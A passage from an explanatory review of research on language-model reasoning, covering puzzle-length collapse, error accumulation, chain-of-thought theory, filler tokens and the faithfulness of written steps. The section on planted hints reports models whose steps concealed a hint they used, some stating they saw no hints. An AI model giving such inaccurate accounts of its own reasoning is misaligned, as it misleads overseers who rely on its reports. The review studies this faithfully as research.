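Some of these "errors" are debatable, though. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people gave the intended answer that it gets colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Such near-unanimity suggests that people understood the story differently. Someone who turns on a stove when there is stew on the table is probably about to heat the stew, whereas coffee on a table is probably there for drinking. Using such knowledge to fill in a story is sensible, and is a mistake only if the solver must stick to the stated facts.

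To find out what made the models resemble people, the researchers ran a model on one problem but replaced the output of a single attention head with that head's output on a slightly different problem. The second problem differed either in the relation, such as a painting being south of Ali instead of north, or only in the content, such as a mountain instead of a painting. This let the researchers rank the heads by whether they affected the answer more through the relation or through the content.

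When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B, its answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. Results from 15 models showed the same pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They add that this doesn't mean either is unable to represent abstract relations, since the models had heads that responded to them.

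The experiment is good evidence about how the models produced human-like answers, but much weaker evidence about people, because it switched off parts of the models and not of human brains. Similar errors don't prove a similar process, since a forgotten carry and a poor estimate can both make a sum wrong by ten. A model trained on human writing could learn to reproduce people's typical mistakes through a different process.

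The comparison with people weakens a common argument against models, which is that a model doesn't reason if its answers depend on irrelevant content. People's answers also depend on irrelevant content, so by the same logic people don't reason either. Anyone who rejects that conclusion about people needs further evidence about models, such as a failure to adapt where people adapt easily. The shuffled alphabets and altered riddles provide such evidence for particular models, because people took the same tests and did well. Human fallibility doesn't excuse those failures, but researchers still need to test people before they call a failure distinctively artificial.

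It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest systems. On the everyday problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, well above people's 71%, and their answers were less like people's because they avoided common mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine how the two models did this, but they suspect that the models still match patterns, using better-adapted abstractions. The scores above for base-nine addition and the altered chess openings come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so they don't show how a reasoning model would handle those rules today.

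## Puzzles that grow longer

Lengthening a puzzle tests whether a solver can keep repeating a procedure, rather than whether it can adapt the procedure to a changed rule. Length is easy to control, and a program can check every step. But as with column addition, occasional slips also lower accuracy on longer problems, so researchers need to work out how much failure slips alone would cause.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023), an early study of this kind, found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included every step.

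Dziri and colleagues then broke the solutions into smaller calculations and counted how often each had appeared in the fine-tuning data. The calculations behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that the models matched familiar pieces of calculation instead of applying a general procedure. When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its training, 82.3% of its correct answers came after written steps that contained at least one error. The model is very unlikely to have reached those answers by carrying out the steps as written.

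Dziri and colleagues also proved a limit on long calculations. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a calculation that has gone wrong recovers with probability at most *c*, the chance of being right after many steps falls towards a value no higher than *c*/(*c* + ε). This is the same expression as the limit for repeated reviews. They assumed that *c* is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. A model that checks its work could have a much larger *c*. With ε at 0.1% and *c* at 5%, the limit is 98%, so the limit is low only for models that seldom repair their errors.

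### Apple's four puzzles

Reasoning models try to correct their own errors, and in June 2025 Apple researchers tested how much this helps. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Farajtabar and colleagues, used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
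| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to *n* |

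The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves, and the whole solution counted as wrong if it contained an illegal move.

Reasoning models write far more than ordinary ones, so the researchers also compared the two kinds with the same number of tokens. This let an ordinary model make more attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored zero, however many tokens they were allowed.

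The reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a puzzle size that depended on the model and the type of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. They wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but started to write less near the point of collapse, even though most were far below their token limits. The drop in length was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no meaningful difference. This is surprising, because following a method should be easier than finding one. The Tower of Hanoi result is more informative, since that algorithm determines every move. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still has to do a long search.

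### Which objections hold

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that six or more pairs cannot cross the river in a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles with no solution. The objection is correct, and the Apple researchers removed those puzzles from a later version of their paper. They replied that performance had mostly collapsed by three pairs, when the puzzle can still be solved.

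Lawsen also argued that the models had reached their output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit, but an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550. The limit therefore can't explain the collapse, as Lawsen acknowledged after correcting an earlier calculation. Lawsen's remaining explanation was that models stop before reaching the limit, and one had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

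*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule or getting any closer to the goal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports a Tower of Hanoi test in which no answer reached the token limit, and concludes that the limit was not the main constraint.

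In River Crossing, length was a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat that holds two, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work. Gemini did not show the early collapse that Apple reported.

Lawsen's other experiment asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. The Apple researchers answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the task to letting a student use software on an integral meant to be solved by hand. The programs show that a model can state a well-known method, but this isn't evidence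 that it can follow the method for hundreds of moves. In Apple's experiment, models still failed when they were given the algorithm.

These objections therefore don't refute the Tower of Hanoi collapse or the models' failure to benefit from the algorithm. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought near the collapse, but this observation doesn't explain why.

### How small errors add up

If a solver makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *t* moves without an error with probability *p*ᵗ. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives the following chances of a flawless solution.

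| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 4% |

The solver uses the same method with the same reliability in every row, yet at 99% accuracy per move it usually solves five disks and seldom solves eight. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. An abrupt collapse can therefore result from small independent errors, and it doesn't by itself show that a model was matching patterns.

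The calculation fits one of Apple's results. DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent, it got 99.3% of moves right and should have solved about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, or less than one in 25 attempts. Farajtabar and colleagues reported that its performance collapsed at nine disks.

They argued against the related explanation that models fail because they pick each token partly at random. At a temperature of zero, which removes this randomness, R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. But a network can make mistakes without any randomness, since its most probable token may be wrong.

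Slips do not explain all of the Apple study's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Even a 5% success rate on that puzzle would mean only about 76% accuracy on each crossing. The model must have struggled to find legal crossings. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

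### Abruptness as a criterion

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave nine kinds of puzzle to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They hypothesized that as the puzzles grew longer, accuracy would fall gradually if a model followed an algorithm and abruptly if it matched patterns. They found abrupt falls, often of more than 50%, and concluded that the models relied on "brittle, heuristic reasoning strategies".

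The criterion doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, as Utsho and colleagues' own paper shows. It gives the chance of solving a puzzle with *n* disks as approximately *p* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where *p* is the chance of getting each move right, and notes that this leads to a sharp collapse. A solver that follows the algorithm with rare slips would therefore count as a pattern matcher. They also found that models broke the rules and lost track of the puzzle's state, but a single slip could cause either error. Their finding that gains on one family of puzzles did not carry over to others is better evidence of narrow methods, because slips alone wouldn't explain it.

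The size of the drop could still be informative. If errors are independent, adding one disk can lower the success rate by at most about 25 percentage points, for example from 50% to 25%. A steeper fall would mean that the errors are not independent or that the model becomes less reliable on larger puzzles, but it wouldn't show that the model lacks a procedure.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how small errors could produce an even steeper fall. In their account, the network slightly misjudges how much attention to pay to each earlier token, these errors build up over a long text, and the model picks a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. The predicted accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, a noise rate, *r*, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong, *q*. When *q* is 2, their formula reduces to

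1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If slips were independent and accuracy at 100 were also 63%, it would be about 80% at 50 and 40% at 200, a much gentler decline.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted many of the results well, and better than a formula that assumes slips are independent, though it failed completely in one case. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit shows that a sudden drop in accuracy needn't mean a change of method, but it doesn't prove that errors in attention are the cause.

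### Where the errors fall

The position of a model's errors is better evidence of its method than its success rate is. If slips are independent and equally likely at every move, they should be spread evenly over the solution. At 99% accuracy per move, half of all first errors should still come within 69 moves, however long the puzzle. Independent slips could therefore explain a result that Farajtabar and colleagues thought significant, that models typically made their first error around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten disks. They also observed that Claude sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten, which is harder to explain this way unless it was chance.

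Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and most models almost always got the first step right. Yet Qwen3-32B, when answering without writing out steps, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

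The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because of the models' earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, later answers became less accurate, even in very large models. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem.

Small differences in accuracy per step led to large differences in how many steps models could complete. When a single request contained many words, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, these figures would correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% accuracy per step. Sinha and colleagues concluded that failures on long tasks should not be mistaken for an inability to reason. Their task supports this conclusion for carrying out a plan, but it doesn't test whether a model would have found the right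 plan.

However, some execution errors recur at particular moves rather than occurring at random. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, most moves were nearly free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had such error-prone moves with 15 checkers of each colour, a puzzle that takes 255 moves, the same as eight-disk Hanoi.

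Taking a vote among several attempts at each move removes occasional slips, so it works well for the Tower of Hanoi. But it can't fix a move that the model usually gets wrong, because the wrong move wins the vote. Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model predict eight moves ahead and combining predictions that started from neighbouring positions. With this method, o4-mini could solve Checker Jumping with 13 checkers of each colour, while predicting one move at a time failed beyond 11.

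We would expect a rule that works in most cases but not all to produce errors that cluster in particular positions, so this clustering is better evidence of a heuristic than the collapse is. The difficult moves also varied from model to model, which suggests that they weren't just the hardest part of the puzzle. But the models could often get these moves right when they looked further ahead, and both OpenAI models were running at low reasoning effort. The results therefore suggest that the models could apply the strategy, but not reliably.

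### Newer models

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. The interview includes no measurements, and the newest OpenAI model that Pushkin and Abbé tested was GPT-5.2. His claim is plausible for puzzles of the size Apple used, but to solve 12-disk Hanoi nine times out of ten without correcting errors, a model could average only about one mistake in 39,000 moves.

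Other evidence suggests that models without tools still had this problem in early 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on artificial problems that grow harder as more steps build on one another. On problems with the longest chains of steps, accuracy was 1% without tools and 88% when the models could write and run code. As with Lawsen's programs, the models could describe a calculation that they couldn't reliably carry out themselves.

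Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that Apple had exposed an "inference horizon", the limit of a model's training and its ability to follow steps. He thinks newer models have extended this limit unevenly, and mostly without learning the underlying algorithms. Higher success rates on longer puzzles can't show whether he is right, because a model that follows an algorithm with fewer mistakes would improve in the same way. A retest of GPT-5.5 or its successors would be more informative if it also recorded which moves were wrong and whether the same ones were wrong each time.

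## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that writes out the moves of a puzzle can read each position back before choosing the next move. If it answers immediately, it has to do all the work inside the network, which can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which can use the results of the layers below it. After the last layer, the network has to produce a token, however hard the question is. It can then run through the stack again with that token added to its input. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens therefore gives the network about 1,000 more passes, each of which can build on the results of earlier ones.

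### Problems that need steps

Suppose a question lists one-way streets, such as A to D, F to B and D to F, and asks whether a driver can get from A to B. The route is A, D, F, B, and each street must start where the previous one ends. A large network could probably trace three streets internally. But Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that no transformer that answers immediately can solve this problem for lists of every length, even with the best possible weights. They also proved how much written steps add, depending on how the number of steps grows with the length of the question.

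| Steps before the answer, for a question of *n* tokens | Rough number if *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that split into parts it can work on at the same time |
| Proportional to log *n* | 10 | Hardly more, and still not the street problem |
| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Any task that consists of updating one of a fixed set of states as each symbol arrives |
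| Proportional to *n*² | 1,000,000 | The street problem (fewer steps may be enough) |
| Any fixed power of *n* | varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of *n* |

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. To answer directly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow in size faster than any power of the problem's length. If it writes out the usual steps, five layers are enough. They also trained small transformers on these tasks and two others. Three-layer models that wrote steps were nearly perfect, while models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers. After training on expressions with up to 15 operations, a three-layer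 model that wrote steps still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

The theorems describe what a transformer could do with suitable weights, not what it learns in training. The limits rest on widely accepted conjectures about computation, and Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results are for a slightly idealised transformer. The limits concern what happens as questions get arbitrarily long, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular model needs steps for a particular question.

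### Necessary, useful and descriptive steps

A written step is necessary if the model can't reach the answer without the information in it. It is useful if it makes a right answer more likely, and descriptive if it correctly reports what determined the answer. A step can have some of these properties without the others. Counting on their fingers helps a child, even if an onlooker learns nothing from the movements. If a pupil copies an answer from a neighbour and then writes out flawless working, the steps played no part in the answer and don't describe where it came from.

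The theorems show that written steps can be necessary, but only in the sense that the text has to hold certain information, which need not be in a form a person could read.

### Dots in place of words

Written steps might help only because they give the network more passes through its layers. If so, meaningless text should work as well. But in earlier tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler text than when they answered directly. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) therefore trained a small version of Llama, with 34 million weights, specifically to use dots as filler.

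In the main task, 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The strings 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. On lists of 12 three-digit strings, the model's accuracy was 100% when a row of dots preceded the answer and 66%, close to guessing, without the dots.

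The dots help because each one gives the network a place to add a different pair of strings. A later layer can then look for a third string that completes one of the pairs. To test whether the network did relevant work at the dots, the researchers froze everything except its last attention layer. They retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots, and with 60% of them the network reached 98% accuracy.

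The model learned to use the dots only under special conditions. Half of its training examples spelled out the sums of the pairs. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on slightly longer lists stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. The model also did not learn to use dots from worked examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning.

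Dots can't remove the limit on serial problems either. A dot is the same whatever the network has just worked out, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with dots still can't solve problems like the one-way streets. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a related result about parity, which is whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. The Coin Flip test depends on the parity of the number of flips. In one idealised kind of transformer, finding parity takes a number of real steps proportional to the length of the list, but the number of dots would have to grow faster than any power of that length.

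Extra computation alone can therefore explain a gain on problems that split into independent parts, but it can't explain every gain from written steps.

### Steps from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues from Kambhampati's group used steps that look meaningful but belong to a different problem. They trained networks with about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of an A* search and a correct path. A* is a standard search method that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step a network wrote.

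For other networks, the researchers shuffled the search records, so each maze came with its own correct path but a search of an unrelated maze. The table shows how often the networks then found a valid path.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on correct steps | Trained on steps from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves carved by a random walk | 0.0% | 11.7% |
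| Randomly placed walls | Randomly placed walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves carved by a random walk | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A network trained on paths with no search records solved only 10.0% of the mazes without loops. The unrelated searches can't have shown the networks how to search the maze they were given, yet they helped at least as much as correct ones. The networks may have used the extra tokens as Pfau's model used dots, or the searches may have taught them something about mazes in general. When the researchers mixed correct and unrelated searches, accuracy fell, then rose again as the share of unrelated ones grew, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than correct content.

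These results are strong evidence that written steps can be useful without describing how the network reaches its answer. They are weaker evidence about networks trained on correct steps. A network trained only on unrelated searches has learned that their content is no guide to the path, which doesn't show that a network trained on correct searches ignores their content too.

The networks trained on correct steps sometimes found a valid path after an invalid search. In mazes without loops, 97.7% of their correct paths followed a fully valid search. In a separate experiment with less training data, this share was 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. On mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths with a valid search from 81.1% to 43.4%. However, a single illegal step makes the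 whole search count as invalid, even if the rest of it was sound and the network used it.

### Altering and deleting steps

A more direct test is to change the steps that a trained model has written and see whether its answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step, stopped the chain there and asked for the final result. They measured how much the alteration changed the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If the two changes in confidence are *N* and *S*, the step's score is

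½(|*N*| + |*S*|).

Suppose the alteration lowers the model's confidence from 92.0% to 91.8% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40.0% to 39.4% when they aren't. The step's score is the average of the two changes, 0.002 and 0.006, which is 0.004. Zhao and colleagues call steps with a score of 0.005 or less "decorative". If confidence had instead fallen from 90% to 40% when the earlier steps weren't intact, the score would have been about 0.25. Such a step could lead the model to the answer by itself, even though the other steps made it unnecessary.

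On the competition problems in MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were checks of earlier work.

The score probably understates the importance of early steps. If the researchers stop a ten-step solution after the second step, the model may have little confidence in its eventual answer with or without the alteration, even if everything later depends on that step. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. A step would also look decorative if the model corrected the wrong number.

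Their deletion experiment partly addresses these objections. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps and gave the model the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. The model could therefore do without many of the low-scoring steps, but its answers clearly depended on some of the others.

Other researchers deleted one step at a time. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that, for more than 90% of the steps four models wrote on MATH-500, deleting that step alone didn't change the answer a judge model produced from the rest. Deleting all of those steps together could still change the answer. If a solution states a subtotal twice, for example, deleting either statement does no harm, but deleting both might. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026)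 also reports that changing a single step rarely mattered, and attributes this to redundancy, because a model can recover the answer from other steps.

If a model uses a step, changing the result in that step should change the answer in a predictable way. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B by altering the network's internal representation of a step instead of its text. In 78.3% of 851 cases, the model gave the answer that would follow from the altered step. Similar changes at random positions had this effect in only 8.9% to 12.5% of cases. Editing the step's text had this effect more often, in 88.2% of cases, so experiments that only edit text may somewhat overstate how much a model relies on its steps.

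This is good evidence that Qwen3-4B's answers usually came from its steps, at least on these questions, which required combining a chain of facts. It is consistent with the GSM8K results, where planted errors led most of the smaller models to wrong answers. It is also compatible with the finding that many steps in long solutions are dispensable, because a model can rely heavily on a few steps and hardly at all on the rest. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps when the chain of facts was longer.

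### Planted hints

Researchers test faithfulness by checking whether the written steps describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, then switches to C when researchers ask again and add "I think the answer is C". If its steps justify C without mentioning the suggestion, they omit something that determined the answer.

In an early demonstration of this kind, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that text favouring a particular answer significantly shifted models' answers, though their steps did not mention it (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Later tests found the same problem in reasoning models, some of which wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then used the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also found in 2025 that reasoning models' steps did not always reflect what had led to their answers. Kambhampati and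 colleagues remark that this result surprised people, which they take as a sign of how readily researchers had assumed that the steps could be trusted.

Training models to reason may make their written steps more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. That test used only MMLU questions and only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, so a faithfulness rate measured with one kind of hint is a poor guide to the rate with other kinds. It is an even poorer guide to faithfulness on ordinary mathematics problems, which contain no hint for the model to conceal.

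If the written steps omit a hint that influenced the answer, they are incomplete, but the model may still have used them to reach it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to try a particular method, and the answer might then follow from the calculation it wrote down. The steps would correctly describe a calculation that the answer depended on, but not why the model chose it. That omission could still matter a great deal to someone reading the steps to check whether the model was improperly influenced.

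### Default strategies on open-ended problems

The written steps can also show which strategies a model appears to use. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) defined 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, checking progress and working backwards from the goal. According to The Decoder, they looked for these elements in 171,485 chains of thought from 17 open models and in 54 solutions that people explained aloud. The conference version covers 192,000 chains from 18 models.

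On well-structured problems such as mathematics, the models used a fairly wide range of reasoning elements. On open-ended ones, such as moral dilemmas and case analyses, they mostly worked forward step by step from the given facts and made simple plausibility checks. Successful solutions to these open-ended problems tended to use a wider variety of elements, such as working backwards or reframing the problem. The models therefore fell back on default strategies when a problem lacked structure. Lack of structure is different from difficulty, since a hard mathematics problem can be very well structured.

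In one checkerboard puzzle, a person found a short argument based on the pattern of colours. DeepSeek-R1 listed coordinates one by one, switched between hypotheses and reached a similar abstraction only after more than 7,000 tokens.

Such labels describe the text, and the maze experiments show that the text can be a poor record of how a network found its answer. People's spoken accounts may be incomplete too. But Li and colleagues also prompted the models to follow structures taken from successful solutions. Several of the stronger models improved, by up to 60% in some open-ended scenarios, while weaker ones such as Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B often did worse. The form of the steps can therefore affect the answer, at least in a model that can follow the instructions. The prompts may only have helped the model retrieve a familiar pattern, and the results may not apply to proprietary models.

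### Whether to call the steps thoughts

In a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kambhampati and colleagues urge researchers to stop calling these tokens thoughts or reasoning traces. They don't dispute that the tokens improve answers, but object mainly to treating them as an explanation that users can rely on. In one of the group's experiments, people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when they saw the steps or a summary of them.

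Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the length of the steps as a measure of effort. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long searches when the start and goal lay in open space, where A* needs very little work. In another of their studies, training on DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering steps improved a model's accuracy more than training on steps that people found easier to follow.

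They suggest thinking of the steps as additions to the prompt that a model has learned to write for itself. If *T* is the task and *A* the added text, all that matters is that

Pr(correct answer given *T* and *A*) > Pr(correct answer given *T* alone).

This condition does not require *A* to make sense to a person. Merrill, who worked on both the theorems and the dots experiment, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful". Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful steps.

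This account explains how dots and unrelated searches can help, but not what the useful text contains. On a long problem like the one-way streets, the text has to carry intermediate results in some form, because the network can't work through the whole sequence in one pass. A network that computes such results, writes them down and uses them is carrying out multi-step inference, even if nobody else can interpret the text, some steps are redundant, or the network's report of its reasoning is unfaithful.

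Kambhampati and colleagues allow for much of this. They limit their claim to what the steps mean to users, and exclude research into how the tokens help the model. They accept that some passages may read like sound reasoning, but think this could be accidental and could become rarer as training rewards only the final answer. Outsiders can't easily check whether such passages have become rarer in the leading systems, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

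Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that users check the solution itself instead of judging it by the steps. This is good advice even when the steps do produce the answer, because they can still contain a mistake.

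## Small models trained on known data, and circuits inside large ones

A model's written steps don't reliably show how it reached its answer, and outsiders rarely know what a large model was trained on. Some researchers therefore train small models on data they generate themselves, so they can be certain a test problem is new. Others change the internal values of a trained network to see which ones determine its answer.

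### Shifting and rotating letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University trained networks from scratch on short strings of letters and two operations (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025). "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. "Rotate" moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. If the instruction is to shift APPL and then rotate it, the network has to write NCCY as an intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. The networks had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights.

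They made no mistakes on combinations of operations in their training data. The table shows their results on combinations left out of it.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
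| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the top two rows, the networks had practised each operation in both positions, yet they almost never carried out the new combination. They performed one operation correctly and then followed the closest pattern from training. For example, a network trained only on shift–rotate had to shift HUSP twice. It correctly shifted HUSP to UHFC, but then rotated that to HFCU.

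The training data help to explain this. In the top row, every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so a network could ignore the rest of the instruction in those problems without making an error. The test used the one combination where this shortcut fails. The result shows that the networks learned the narrower rule when the data allowed it, but not that they would have learned it if the data had ruled it out.

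The bottom two rows show right answers after wrong steps. Shifting and rotating give the same result in either order, so a network could ignore the instruction, follow its usual order and still be right. Zhao and colleagues then replaced shifting with reversal, because the order of reversal and rotation changes the result, and accuracy fell to zero on the order the network had not practised.

The networks also failed on strings of new lengths. After training only on four-letter strings, they got no three- or five-letter strings right, and one gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. Similar failures on new operations were quickly fixed by further training, even when the new examples made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that adds one case without giving the network a general method.

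They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning becomes "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they support this with a theorem. Let *B* be the largest possible error on a problem, *n* the number of training examples, and Δ the distance between the training and test problems on a scale from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − δ, the expected test error is at most

training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

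If none of the test problems could have occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible error. The theorem is therefore consistent with any result from perfect success to complete failure on new combinations and new lengths. Those are the cases that matter here, so the evidence for the mirage has to come from the experiments.

Goedecke's blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* objects that a network with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. He also argues that applying fixed operations is computation, not reasoning, because it leaves no room to try another approach, and that people do badly outside their field too. The argument about computation is the least convincing, because a task requires multi-step inference if each step depends on the one before it, even if the steps are fixed. But letter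 puzzles do leave out the searching and backtracking that reasoning models do on hard problems.

The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because the current version of the study includes networks with 3 billion weights, as well as two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which the researchers fine-tuned on the puzzles. Both models got every practised combination right but only 8.52% and 0.01% of the new ones, respectively. However, the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples. That much training on a very narrow task could make almost any model rigid on it, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models handle new problems in ordinary use.

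### Word problems with trillions of templates

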